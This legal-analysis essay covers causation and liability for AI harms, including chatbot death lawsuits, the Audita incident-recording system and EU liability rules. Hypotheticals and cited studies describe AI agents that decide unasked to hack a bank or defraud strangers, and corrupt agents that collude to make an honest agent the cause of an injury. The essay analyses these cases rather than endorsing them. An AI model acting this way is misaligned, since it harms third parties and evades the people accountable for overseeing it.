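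Whether an AI system's failure was foreseeable depends partly on how broadly the court describes it. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) notes that experts expect AI systems to pursue goals their makers did not intend, but can rarely predict the particular failure. She wants courts to ask only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. Otherwise, developers could escape liability by pointing out that each failure was new.

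Her concern is reasonable, but a court that asked only whether AI might cause some kind of harm would never excuse anyone. The risk rule provides a limit. If the developer's fault was failing to test whether the assistant would attack computer systems, a hack of any bank is within the risk. If the same assistant wrongly told someone that a poisonous mushroom was edible, the resulting illness would be outside it.

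Brown is in a better position than the developer. Asking for money is not careless unless he had some reason to expect a crime, so a claim against him would probably fail for lack of breach. The court would then not need to decide whether the assistant broke the chain of causation between his request and the loss.

Whether the assistant counts as another agent also matters if an analyst uses the path-specific formula of Richens and colleagues and leaves out paths through other agents. If it does count, the analyst holds the hack fixed whatever the developer does, and the harm attributed to the developer is zero. If the analyst includes the path through the assistant, and proper tests would have prevented the hack, the harm attributed to the developer is the whole loss. The second answer is better because the tests exist to stop the assistant from doing this sort of thing, which makes the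 developer like the decorator who left the door unlocked for a thief.

### Who bears the loss

Courts could treat an AI system in at least four ways, which put the loss on different people.

| Treatment | Who may have to pay | When the victim bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A careless user or developer | Nobody was careless, or no duty covers this type of loss |
| Product | The business that supplied it, if it was defective | The business never supplied it commercially, or the court decides that software is a service |
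| Employee-like agent | Whoever the system was working for, even without personal fault | The act had nothing to do with the system's task, or would not be a tort if a person did it |
| Independent intervener | In theory the AI system, which has no money | Always |

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to provide the discount. California has since passed a statute that, according to Ramakrishnan, bars defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Claimants there still have to prove the elements of their claim.

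If the system is a tool, ordinary negligence applies to the people who made and used it. Ramakrishnan favours negligence but identifies a gap in it, because American law usually imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. If a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable and the agent decides to defraud a stranger, the stranger would usually have no negligence claim against the developer, even a careless one. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to compensate a lender who had relied on accountants' carelessly prepared audit report. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making market predictions. Anyone who lost money by following the parrot's advice would have no claim against the trader.

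The same rule might complicate a claim over stolen bank deposits, in which case the court would never reach the question of intervening acts. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty so that developers would have to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This would also deal with the causation problem, because the agent's wrongdoing would be what the duty was meant to prevent.

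Product liability has different gaps. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. The rules also apply only to things that a business sells or distributes, so they would not cover a model that a company uses only internally or one stolen from it. Some courts judge a product by what its consumers expect, which gives bystanders little protection. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which someone had turned fertiliser into a weapon. A federal appeals court dismissed a victim's claim against the manufacturer because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

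Under the third option, an employer pays for torts that an employee commits in the course of the job, but not for torts committed on a "frolic," when the employee goes off on private business. Lior and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether AI agents can go on frolics. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies but defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, and thinks a court would have to stretch the doctrine to make anyone pay. Lior argues that an AI agent exists only to carry out tasks its creators gave it, so nothing it does can fall outside them.

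Her reason is doubtful for general-purpose systems, which can form plans that nobody assigned. A better argument for her conclusion is that the victim of an employee's frolic can at least sue the employee, whereas the victim of an AI agent's frolic would have nobody to sue.

Lior would place liability on whoever was best able to monitor and direct the AI agent. She expects this to be mainly the developer at first, and increasingly the operator as agents become common. If several parties share control, each would be liable for the full loss.

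Ramakrishnan objects that this approach makes courts ask whether the model behaved reasonably, when they should ask about the developer. One way to judge a medical model is to compare its error rate with that of competent doctors. But if nearly all competent doctors use the model, it can hardly fall below their standard, however many patients it misdiagnoses. This objection is strong where the model makes a mistake, but has less force against holding someone liable for a deliberate theft, since a court needs no standard of care to see that hacking a bank is wrong. Ramakrishnan accepts that intentional wrongs pose little conceptual difficulty.

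### The Ninth Circuit and the shopping agent

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated an AI agent as a tool, though the case was brought under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, and not in tort. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop for its users, and had won an order temporarily barring the Assistant from its site. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to win under the statute. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers.

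They reached this conclusion even though Perplexity remains involved. In their description, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site.

The judges expressly left tort claims open and limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them. They were also interpreting a statute with criminal penalties and worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of people who use AI agents.

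The reasoning would be hard to apply to Brown's case in any event, because Perplexity's users had asked the Assistant to find things on Amazon, while Brown never chose a bank or asked for a break-in. Stockopedia reported that one of the judges asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" A court could hardly avoid that question if an agent had picked both the target and the crime.

### How people divide causation between a person and an AI system

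Carro and Lagnado ran five online studies in Britain and the United States using versions of the Brown story. Fifty people took part in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Each participant read one version and rated everyone involved from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how far they could have foreseen the outcome. Participants also rated how likely the harm would have been without each of those involved. The table gives the average causality ratings.

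| Study and story | Human | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brown asks for money, AI decides to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| 2. Brown orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| 2. Brown asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| 2. AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| 3. AI orders the hack, Brown carries it out | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| 3. AI asks for money, Brown decides to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
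| 4. Brown orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4. Brown asks for money, developer had skipped tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5. Brown orders the hack, AI has two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 and 56.7 | |
| 5. Brown asks for money, AI has two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 and 78.4 | |

In Study 1, participants also blamed the AI system more than Brown, by 78.4 to 45. When Brown dictated the means in Study 2, participants rated him the main cause, even though the AI system still carried out the hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system following orders as a mechanism that passes on the user's decision. Giving the system more independence made little further difference. In the third version of Study 2, Brown only told the AI system about his political ambitions, and it decided to acquire money and power. His causality rating was 48.0, about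 the same as when he asked for money.

Study 3 swapped the roles. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants rated Brown as more of a cause in either role. When one party only asked for money, participants gave the higher rating to whichever party decided to hack. A human who made that decision scored 92.7, compared with 79.5 for an AI system. This might suggest that an AI system's decision is a weaker intervening act than a person's, but the studies cannot establish this because they lack a story in which one human asks another for money and the second decides to rob a bank.

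Study 4 added the developer. In the version where Brown only asks for money, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI system but more blameworthy (82.2 versus 68.5). Carro and Lagnado point out that this conflicts with the idea of a "responsibility gap," in which nobody is responsible for what autonomous systems do.

They also report that adding the developer reduced Brown's causality rating from 50.9 to 38.1. The evidence for this is weak because Brown explained in Study 2 that he wanted the money for a political campaign, and Study 4 left that explanation out. Study 1 also left it out and had no developer, and Brown's rating there was 42.2, not far from 38.1.

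Study 5 described the AI system as a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. When Brown only asked for money, his score fell to 25.0, well below his score in Study 1 or Study 2. His conduct had not changed, and splitting the system into two parts was no reason to think his request mattered less.

These results help predict how jurors might react. American juries often decide causation, and Lior notes that the Restatement leaves it to jurors' "judgment and common sense" to decide how generally to frame questions of foreseeability. A developer that skipped safety tests should not expect jurors to put all the responsibility on its AI system. Lawyers for a user might benefit from describing the system in as many parts as possible.

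The ratings do not show what the law is or should be. Participants received no instructions about legal tests, and the stories stated as fact what the parties to a real case would dispute. A high score for the AI system has no direct legal equivalent, since a court cannot order software to pay damages.

Participants also were not applying the but-for test. In the version of Study 4 where Brown orders the hack, they put the chance that the harm would have happened without him at 58.8 on average. A court that agreed with that estimate would find that he was not a factual cause, yet his causality rating was 85.7.

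### When a person acts after the AI system

The order of events is reversed in the main chatbot lawsuits, where a person does the final act after talking to an AI system. Sewell Setzer, an American teenager, killed himself in 2024 after becoming emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot, and his family blames the chatbot for his death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the chatbot caused his death. Character.AI and Google later agreed to settle this case and four related ones, according to a January 2026 news report that Ramakrishnan cites.

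The family of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT was to blame for his suicide. Seven more suits against the company followed on one day in November. In December, another suit alleged that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The San Francisco litigation was continuing in late 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families who did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

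If the allegations are true, Moore's conditions do little to help the companies in these cases. A young or severely distressed person may not be a fully responsible agent, and someone who harms only themself is not culpable in the way an attacker is. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide would also have helped supply the motive. The claimants say the man who killed his mother was psychotic, so he too would probably not break the chain of causation. The families must still prove factual cause.

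The developer's duty may also extend beyond a single conversation. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who shows signs of being suicidal while talking to one model and, a week later, asks another model from the same developer about tall buildings nearby. Nothing in the second conversation suggests a risk, so a court that looked only at the second model's behaviour would find nothing wrong, but the developer may have been careless in not connecting the two conversations.

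The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are harder for the claimants. In one, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

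OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim over the FSU shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot rely on the constitutional protection of free speech, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

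A gunman who is sane and acts freely meets all of Moore's conditions, unless ChatGPT supplied his motive. His crime would therefore ordinarily break the chain of causation, and the claimants need to show that OpenAI had a duty to guard against it. American courts have been reluctant to impose such duties on ordinary businesses. For example, according to a Restatement comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan also thinks it implausible that a developer should be liable just because its model taught someone to code well enough to steal from a crypto wallet.

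A chatbot differs from a car dealer if the user reveals a planned attack while asking for help with it. The claimants' case is therefore strongest if the conversations contained clear warning signs that a reasonable developer would have detected and acted on. If the conversations contained only questions that many harmless users also ask, OpenAI's position is much closer to the car dealer's.

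## Proving what an AI system would have done otherwise

Even if a developer had a duty to prevent an injury and breached it, the victim must still show that careful conduct would have prevented the injury. With a human defendant, the court usually imagines one person doing one thing differently, but with an AI system that learned its behaviour from data, the court could imagine changing any of several things.

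### One wrong answer and four alternatives

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a health chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot tells him that he can. He takes it for a week, and it causes a stomach bleed. He would have followed any warning. The developer had released the chatbot even though its own tests showed many wrong answers about combining drugs. The percentages below are invented.

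| What the court changes | What happens instead | Chance he avoids the bleed | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output | The chatbot warns him | 100% | Yes |
| The filter | A filter that refers drug questions to a pharmacist catches 45% of questions worded like his | 45% | No |
| The training | A model trained on better medical data warns him 70% of the time | 70% | Yes |
| The release | There is no chatbot, and he probably takes the ibuprofen without asking anyone | 20% | No |

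If a human pharmacist had given this answer, giving it would have been the breach, so the court would ask what would have happened had the answer been different. But nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words. The company's breach came earlier, when it built, tested or released the system, so the court should imagine only that breach corrected. The man loses if the company's only fault was leaving out the filter, but wins if its fault was choosing the training data carelessly.

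Correcting the breach settles the comparison when there was only one careful thing to do, but often there were several. If a reasonable developer would have either added the filter or retrained the model, the company will argue for the filter and the man will argue for retraining, and the court cannot choose between them based on the duty alone.

The release row also complicates Wright's objection to removing the whole of a defendant's conduct. Removing the speeding driver's whole journey made causation too easy to prove, but removing the chatbot makes it harder to prove, because the man would have gone ahead without advice.

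### Random answers, updates and opaque reasoning

The 70% figure for retraining assumes that the two models' errors are independent. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the released model approves the ibuprofen 50% of the time and the retrained model approves it 30% of the time. Given that the released model approved it on this occasion, the chance that the retrained model would have given a warning instead depends on how the two models' errors are related.

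| Relation between the errors | Chance that retraining would have prevented this one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 70% |
| The retrained model errs only when the released model would too | 20/50 = 40% |
| The two models never err on the same occasion | 100% |

All three rows are consistent with the same error rates, but the man loses in the second. The 40% in that row is the lower bound on the probability of necessity from the section on the but-for test.

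If a tester gives both models the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, the result may reflect a programming convention more than what would have happened. The word that a given seed selects can depend on the order in which the software lists the possible words. Changing that order could change the retrained model's output for that seed, even though both models' error rates would stay the same.

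Updates can make it hard to prove what the system would have done, because by the time of a trial the company may have replaced the model, its hidden instructions and the sources it searches. Training is also partly random, so "a model trained on better data" describes many possible models, which may give the man different answers.

Opaque reasoning makes the fault harder to find. Lior notes in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* that companies often claim they cannot know how their system reached a harmful decision. The but-for test doesn't always require that knowledge. If a filter would have blocked a harmful answer, it does not matter why the model gave it. The model's reasoning matters more when a claimant has to trace the answer to a particular fault, such as mislabelled medical records.

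### Rerunning the software

Some scholars expect computers to make causation easier to prove. In *Causal AI*, Wagner (2024) argues that structural causal models could let courts "see" causation in non-experimental data. He expects most of the progress to be in what he calls forward-looking causation, or whether a type of act tends to cause a type of harm, but courts need to know whether a particular act caused a particular harm. He also warns that a wrong model gives wrong conclusions even with good data, and that the real cause may be missing from the data.

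Software offers a more direct method because people can run it again. Wagner points out that randomised trials are expensive and that researchers cannot ethically make people take a suspected poison. A tester can ask a saved copy of the chatbot the man's question ten thousand times, with and without a filter, and hurt nobody. No court could have done that with the doctor in *Barnett*. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, describes the relation between an AI system's inputs and outputs as deterministic. Kim sees the main difficulty as many people's conduct contributing to the harm.

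How much a rerun helps depends on which alternative the court has chosen. If the filter always treats the same words in the same way, running it on the man's exact question replaces the 45% with a yes or a no. Testing retraining requires building a model that the company never built, and the test would give only error rates, which would not narrow the range of 40% to 100%. If the alternative is not releasing the chatbot, there is nothing to rerun, because the answer depends on what the man would have done. Rerunning the chatbot also cannot confirm the example's assumption that he would have followed a warning.

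Causation may therefore be easier to prove for what happened inside the AI system, provided someone preserved everything that influenced its output.

### A record that allows reruns

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system for keeping such records when several AI agents, robots and people work together. It analyses an incident in four steps:

1. **Record the messages.** Each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the record so that anyone can detect later changes.
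2. **Check that each effect arrived.** The system drops any command whose intended effect never reached the outcome. If a safety lock blocked an order to move a robot arm, for example, that order did not cause the injury.
3. **Grade the remaining messages.** The system looks for sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, with no superfluous members. It may hold some other messages fixed while doing so. Each set's grade is 1 divided by the number of messages removed plus the number held fixed, and an agent receives the highest grade of any set that includes one of its messages.
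4. **Replay the incident.** The system removes the supposed cause and runs the software again. If the risk of the outcome does not fall by a chosen minimum, it does not report the cause.

The model also includes failures to act. If an agent had a registered duty to send a halt order and did not send one, the missing order becomes a variable.

The grades extend Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Audita grades every member of a joint cause, so each of the merged fires would receive 1/2, even though the fires are a cause only together under Halpern's later definition.

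### The proof that Audita matches the NESS test

Du and Chen prove that Audita finds the same causes as the NESS test if the model is monotone, meaning that adding a message or an omission can never prevent the outcome. Suppose a robot arm will injure a worker if a planner orders it to move and at least one of two sensors reports that the area is clear. The planner gives the order and both sensors send the report.

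The injury has two minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets that are enough to cause it and contain nothing superfluous. One contains the order and the first sensor's report, and the other contains the order and the second sensor's report. To prevent the injury, we must remove at least one message from each set. Removing the order alone is enough, so the order gets a grade of 1. If we keep the order, we must remove both reports, so each report gets 1/2. All three messages pass the NESS test.

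The same reasoning proves the general case. In a monotone model, holding other messages fixed never helps prevent the outcome, so we can ignore that option. A cause is then a set that contains at least one member of every minimal sufficient set and no unnecessary members.

For each message in such a cause, there must be a minimal sufficient set from which we removed only that message, because otherwise we could have left it in place. The message is therefore a necessary element of that set and passes the NESS test.

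Any message that passes the NESS test belongs to a minimal sufficient set S. Every other minimal sufficient set has at least one member outside S. If we remove those outside members along with the message, we prevent the outcome. We can then put back any outside members whose removal wasn't needed, but not the message. Nothing else we removed belongs to S, so restoring the message would complete S and produce the outcome. The message is therefore part of a cause.

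The proof does not cover models in which one act can prevent another. The trainee assassin case is an example, because the trainee's shot stops the supervisor from firing.

### What the tests found

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems, and on simulated robot accidents based on patterns in 42 public accident records. The table shows the average error in assigning responsibility, where 0 is perfect.

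| Method | Maths teams | Robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model who was responsible | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Remove one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Average each agent's effect across different groups (Shapley value) | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without its rules about duty | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Full Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita identified no culprit, while language models identified one every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

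Audita's perfect score on robot accidents is less impressive because the correct answers used the same kind of graded responsibility that Audita calculates. A method that names one culprit cannot match those answers when two agents share responsibility. On 184 records of failures that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, while language models did so between 41.3% and 51.1% of the time. Audita's advantage therefore seems to depend on rerunning the failures.

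The guarantees rest on three assumptions.

**The software can run again exactly as before.** This requires the same model, seeds and tools. Du and Chen replay incidents one at a time, because running several together changes the order of rounding and can alter the output. Exact replay may be impossible for the many companies that use models hosted by someone else. In that case, Audita runs the incident repeatedly with and without a message, and estimates how much removing it lowers the risk. With 1,000 runs of each version and 95% confidence, the observed fall must exceed the chosen minimum by about nine percentage points. A fall in risk answers Wagner's forward-looking question but, as with retraining the chatbot, can leave the probability of necessity uncertain.

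Audita assumes that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not assign the missing share to other agents.

**Nobody steals a signing key.** An agent with its own valid key may still behave as badly as it likes.

### How colluding agents can make an innocent one a cause

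Suppose an honest stock-keeping agent reports every morning that a shelf is full. A corrupt agent secretly decides to send a forklift into an aisle where someone is working if the report arrives, and to behave normally otherwise. The report arrives and the forklift hits the worker. The worker would have been safe without the report, so the report is a but-for cause of the injury. Replaying the events without the report confirms this, and the honest agent receives a grade of 1.

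Du and Chen call this kind of attack "conditioning." In another attack, the corrupt agents make an injury that would have happened anyway depend on the honest agent's message. Du and Chen tried both attacks in 600 simulated incidents, and the honest agent became a full cause every time. A better record would not have helped, because nothing in the record was false.

Audita never classified the honest agent as culpable, however, because culpability requires a breach as well as causation. Breach depends only on what the agent itself did, given the information it had received, so sending a report does not become a breach when other agents make that report dangerous. Du and Chen acknowledge that this protection follows from how they define culpability. Audita can also identify the attackers by replacing their conduct with their normal behaviour and checking whether the injury still depends on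 the honest agent.

The harm formula of Richens and colleagues needs the same protection. If the default is to send no report, the formula gives a harm of 1 for the honest agent. If the default is to send the report, as the agent's duty required, the harm is 0.

Requiring a breach also has a drawback, because an agent that follows every rule but injures someone through an honest mistake is not culpable. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm, because an honest mistake belongs to both groups. Culpability also depends heavily on the choice of rules. When Du and Chen changed the registered duties but kept the causal facts the same, the findings on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

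### How the law responds to missing proof

Most victims will not have a signed record or a copy of the model. In the United States, they can use pre-trial discovery to demand evidence from the defendant. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury can also infer negligence from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) argues that conventional negligence law can handle the complexity of robots, and that data logs can support such an inference even if nobody finds the faulty code.

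Lior suggests market-share liability for cases where nobody can tell which company's AI caused the harm. She thinks AI systems are similar enough for the comparison with DES to work. That seems doubtful, because two chatbots can have very different error rates, whereas the makers of DES used the same formula.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 makes businesses liable for defective products, including software such as AI, without proof of carelessness. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that businesses put on the market from that date. It is not part of English or American law.

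Many countries were late in implementing the EU Product Liability Directive. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had prepared draft laws, and five had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

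Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Reed Smith notes that the court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a huge file of model data.

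Article 10 contains several presumptions, which a court must accept unless the defendant disproves them. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, analysed the draft versions, on which the final rules build:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
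| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Wagner thinks the last row describes a lower standard of proof rather than a true presumption. He reads "likely" as more likely than not. That standard would help claimants in Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced of a fact, but it would add little in England, where courts already use the balance of probabilities.

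Suppose the man with the stomach bleed sues under the directive, and the company refuses to hand over its test results. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective. A bleed is a typical result of wrongly approving ibuprofen for someone on warfarin, so the court also presumes causation. The man no longer has to show that a filter or better training would have prevented the bleed. The company could still win by proving, for instance, that he took the ibuprofen before reading the answer.

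The company could also defend itself by arguing that a chatbot's advice is information, since Wagner notes that the EU's Court of Justice has excluded printed information from product liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose AI agent only lost their money.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

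The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022 to help people bring negligence claims over AI. Its presumption of causation would have addressed the problem in the chatbot example more directly. Wagner explains that the presumption covered only the link between the defendant's breach and the AI system's output. The claimant still had to establish the breach, prove that the output led to the damage, and show that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. For systems the EU did not classify as high-risk, the presumption also applied only if the court found that proving the link was excessively difficult.

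Wagner doubted that the proposal was worth its complexity, because the Product Liability Directive already covered most claims against manufacturers. He thought it would matter mainly for commercial property, personality rights such as privacy, and some financial losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. By October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) had reported renewed calls for legislation, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described a split among EU lawmakers over whether to bring the rules back.

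### Whether a presumption is evidence of harm

A presumption determines which party a court favours when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not change what happened to the man. If retraining would have saved him with a probability between 40% and 100%, that range is the same after the court presumes causation, although he receives full compensation.

Some presumptions rest on evidence. If a type of damage usually follows from a type of defect, finding both makes a causal link more probable. A company's refusal to disclose its tests may also suggest that the results were bad. But the company might refuse because it fears revealing trade secrets, and the court would apply the presumption anyway. That rule is fair because the company, not the victim, controls the evidence. It also gives companies a reason to keep good records.

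If there is a 40% probability that an AI system caused an injury, a measure of harm should use 40%, even if a court would presume causation. An AI agent trained on the presumed figure of 100% could lower its measured harm by improving its records while injuring just as many people.

Audita shows the uncertainty that missing records create. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause an accident, so each has a grade of 1/2, and someone deletes one of them from the record. Audita reports the remaining command's grade as a range from 1/2 to 1 and identifies the agent whose message is missing. A court could still decide that whoever deleted the message should pay.

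## A harm definition built from the legal steps

When two lawyers disagree about a negligence claim, they can usually identify which step they disagree on. The formal definitions make this harder because each combines several steps into one verdict or number. The four-step procedure below keeps the steps separate. It draws on the legal rules and the two formal definitions but is original to this reference. No court uses it, and neither group of researchers has proposed it.

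### The four steps

| Step | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the norm | Whose conduct is in question, what they could have done, and the duty, promise or guideline that applied | The required action, and the risks that the norm exists to prevent |
| 2. Test contribution | A causal model and a record of what happened | Whether the action was a cause of the injury, and the probability that the required action would have prevented it |
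| 3. Limit the scope | The risks from step 1, and the causal paths from the action to the injury | The injuries for which the actor must answer |
| 4. Measure the loss | The person's utility in each outcome | How much worse off the person is than under the required action, and than if the actor had done nothing |

Both formal definitions lack a rule for choosing a default, and step 1 supplies one. Beckers and colleagues discuss a villain who sprays tear gas into one of his victim's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Compared with what the villain would otherwise have done, the spray left the victim better off. But his duty was not to spray anyone, so the default is to leave the victim alone, and compared with that, the spray did harm.

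The norm also helps the modeller decide which alternatives belong in the model. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a woman pulls a drowning swimmer out of a river by the arm and breaks it. They leave the modeller to decide whether she could have rescued the swimmer without breaking the arm, but a court would ask whether a reasonable rescuer could have done so in that river.

Step 2 has two outputs because they can differ. In *Kingston*, the railway's fire was a cause of the loss under the NESS test, although the other fire would have burned the property anyway. In such cases, step 4 should remove every contributing wrong from the baseline, as proposed in the section on the baseline. Otherwise, the comparison would show no loss from either fire.

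Step 4 uses the formula of Richens and colleagues twice, once for each comparison, and reports the two figures separately. In the rare allergy case, a hospital can use the first figure to judge its doctor and the second to judge the drug.

### The car that hit the fence

Beckers and colleagues begin their paper with a self-driving car on a highway that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away, so the software steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt. His utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if he had hit the stationary car and 1 if he had escaped injury. Bob says that with a warning he could have swerved around the stationary car.

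The manufacturer gave the software only two options, doing nothing or steering into the fence. If the default utility is 1, Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob. They hold fixed the fact that he never hit the stationary car, so without the fence he would have been unhurt. The car did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would actually have led to a worse crash. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), subtracts the actual utility from either the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. This gives a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or zero for strict harm.

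If the default action is to do nothing, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0 and a benefit of 0.5.

Both verdicts change if the software could have warned Bob and he is right about his driving. Beckers and colleagues would find strict harm. The other formula, with the warning as the default action, gives a harm of 0.5 and no benefit. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute. They think it is enough that the model shows exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree.

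A court would have to settle it by asking what a careful manufacturer would have designed the car to do. The court would probably start with the brakes, which the example leaves out. A car at 70 mph covers about 250 metres in eight seconds, and Britain's Highway Code gives a stopping distance of 96 metres. Even if braking was somehow impossible, the manufacturer could have given Bob more time by fitting a better sensor or making the car drive more slowly. A car that detects obstacles 250 metres away has eight seconds at 70 mph but ten at 56 mph.

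The next table shows three possible findings about a careful design, using invented percentages. In each case, the car still steers into the fence if Bob does not respond.

| What a careful design would have done | Chance that Bob escapes injury | Result in negligence | Expected loss compared with the careful design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered into the fence without a warning | 0% | No breach | 0 |
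| Warned Bob at eight seconds | 30% | Breach, but probably not a cause | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Detected the obstacle earlier and warned him at twelve seconds | 80% | Breach caused the injury, so Bob recovers the full 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |

In all three rows, steering into the fence was a cause of Bob's injury and left him 0.5 better off than doing nothing would have. Those facts hold whatever the law says, but the legal verdict depends on whether a careful design would have alerted him sooner.

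Step 3 makes no difference here, because a timely warning exists to prevent this kind of crash. It would matter more if someone had parked the stationary car there to cause an accident. A deliberate wrong often breaks the chain of causation, but a duty to detect obstacles applies however the obstacles got there, so the manufacturer would remain responsible.

Bob wanted to swerve into the oncoming lane, but his own utility leaves out the people driving there. The manufacturer owes them a duty too, and if a warning at eight seconds would startle many drivers into hitting them, a careful design might not give one.

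### AI agents designed to follow the law

Step 1 requires somebody to find the norm, and an AI agent may have to do this itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents should refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The law would impose duties on the agents without necessarily giving them rights. Some critics object that AI agents are only tools. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to retract it.

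The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) give reasons for constraining AI agents with law instead of moral principles. Democratic legislatures enact law, it comes from a known set of sources, it is usually more precise, and courts can resolve disputes about it. These are also good reasons to base default actions on legal duties.

The proposal contributes much less to step 2. O'Keefe and colleagues finish with ten research questions, including which laws an agent should follow, how strictly it should follow them and how to judge its mental state, but none is about causation. This omission hardly matters for many laws. For example, an agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with a ban on deceptive business practices, and nobody has to trace what its statements caused. The omission matters more for negligence, because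 a claimant must prove damage. O'Keefe and colleagues also suspect that it may sometimes be harder to tell whether an agent was negligent than whether it intended something.

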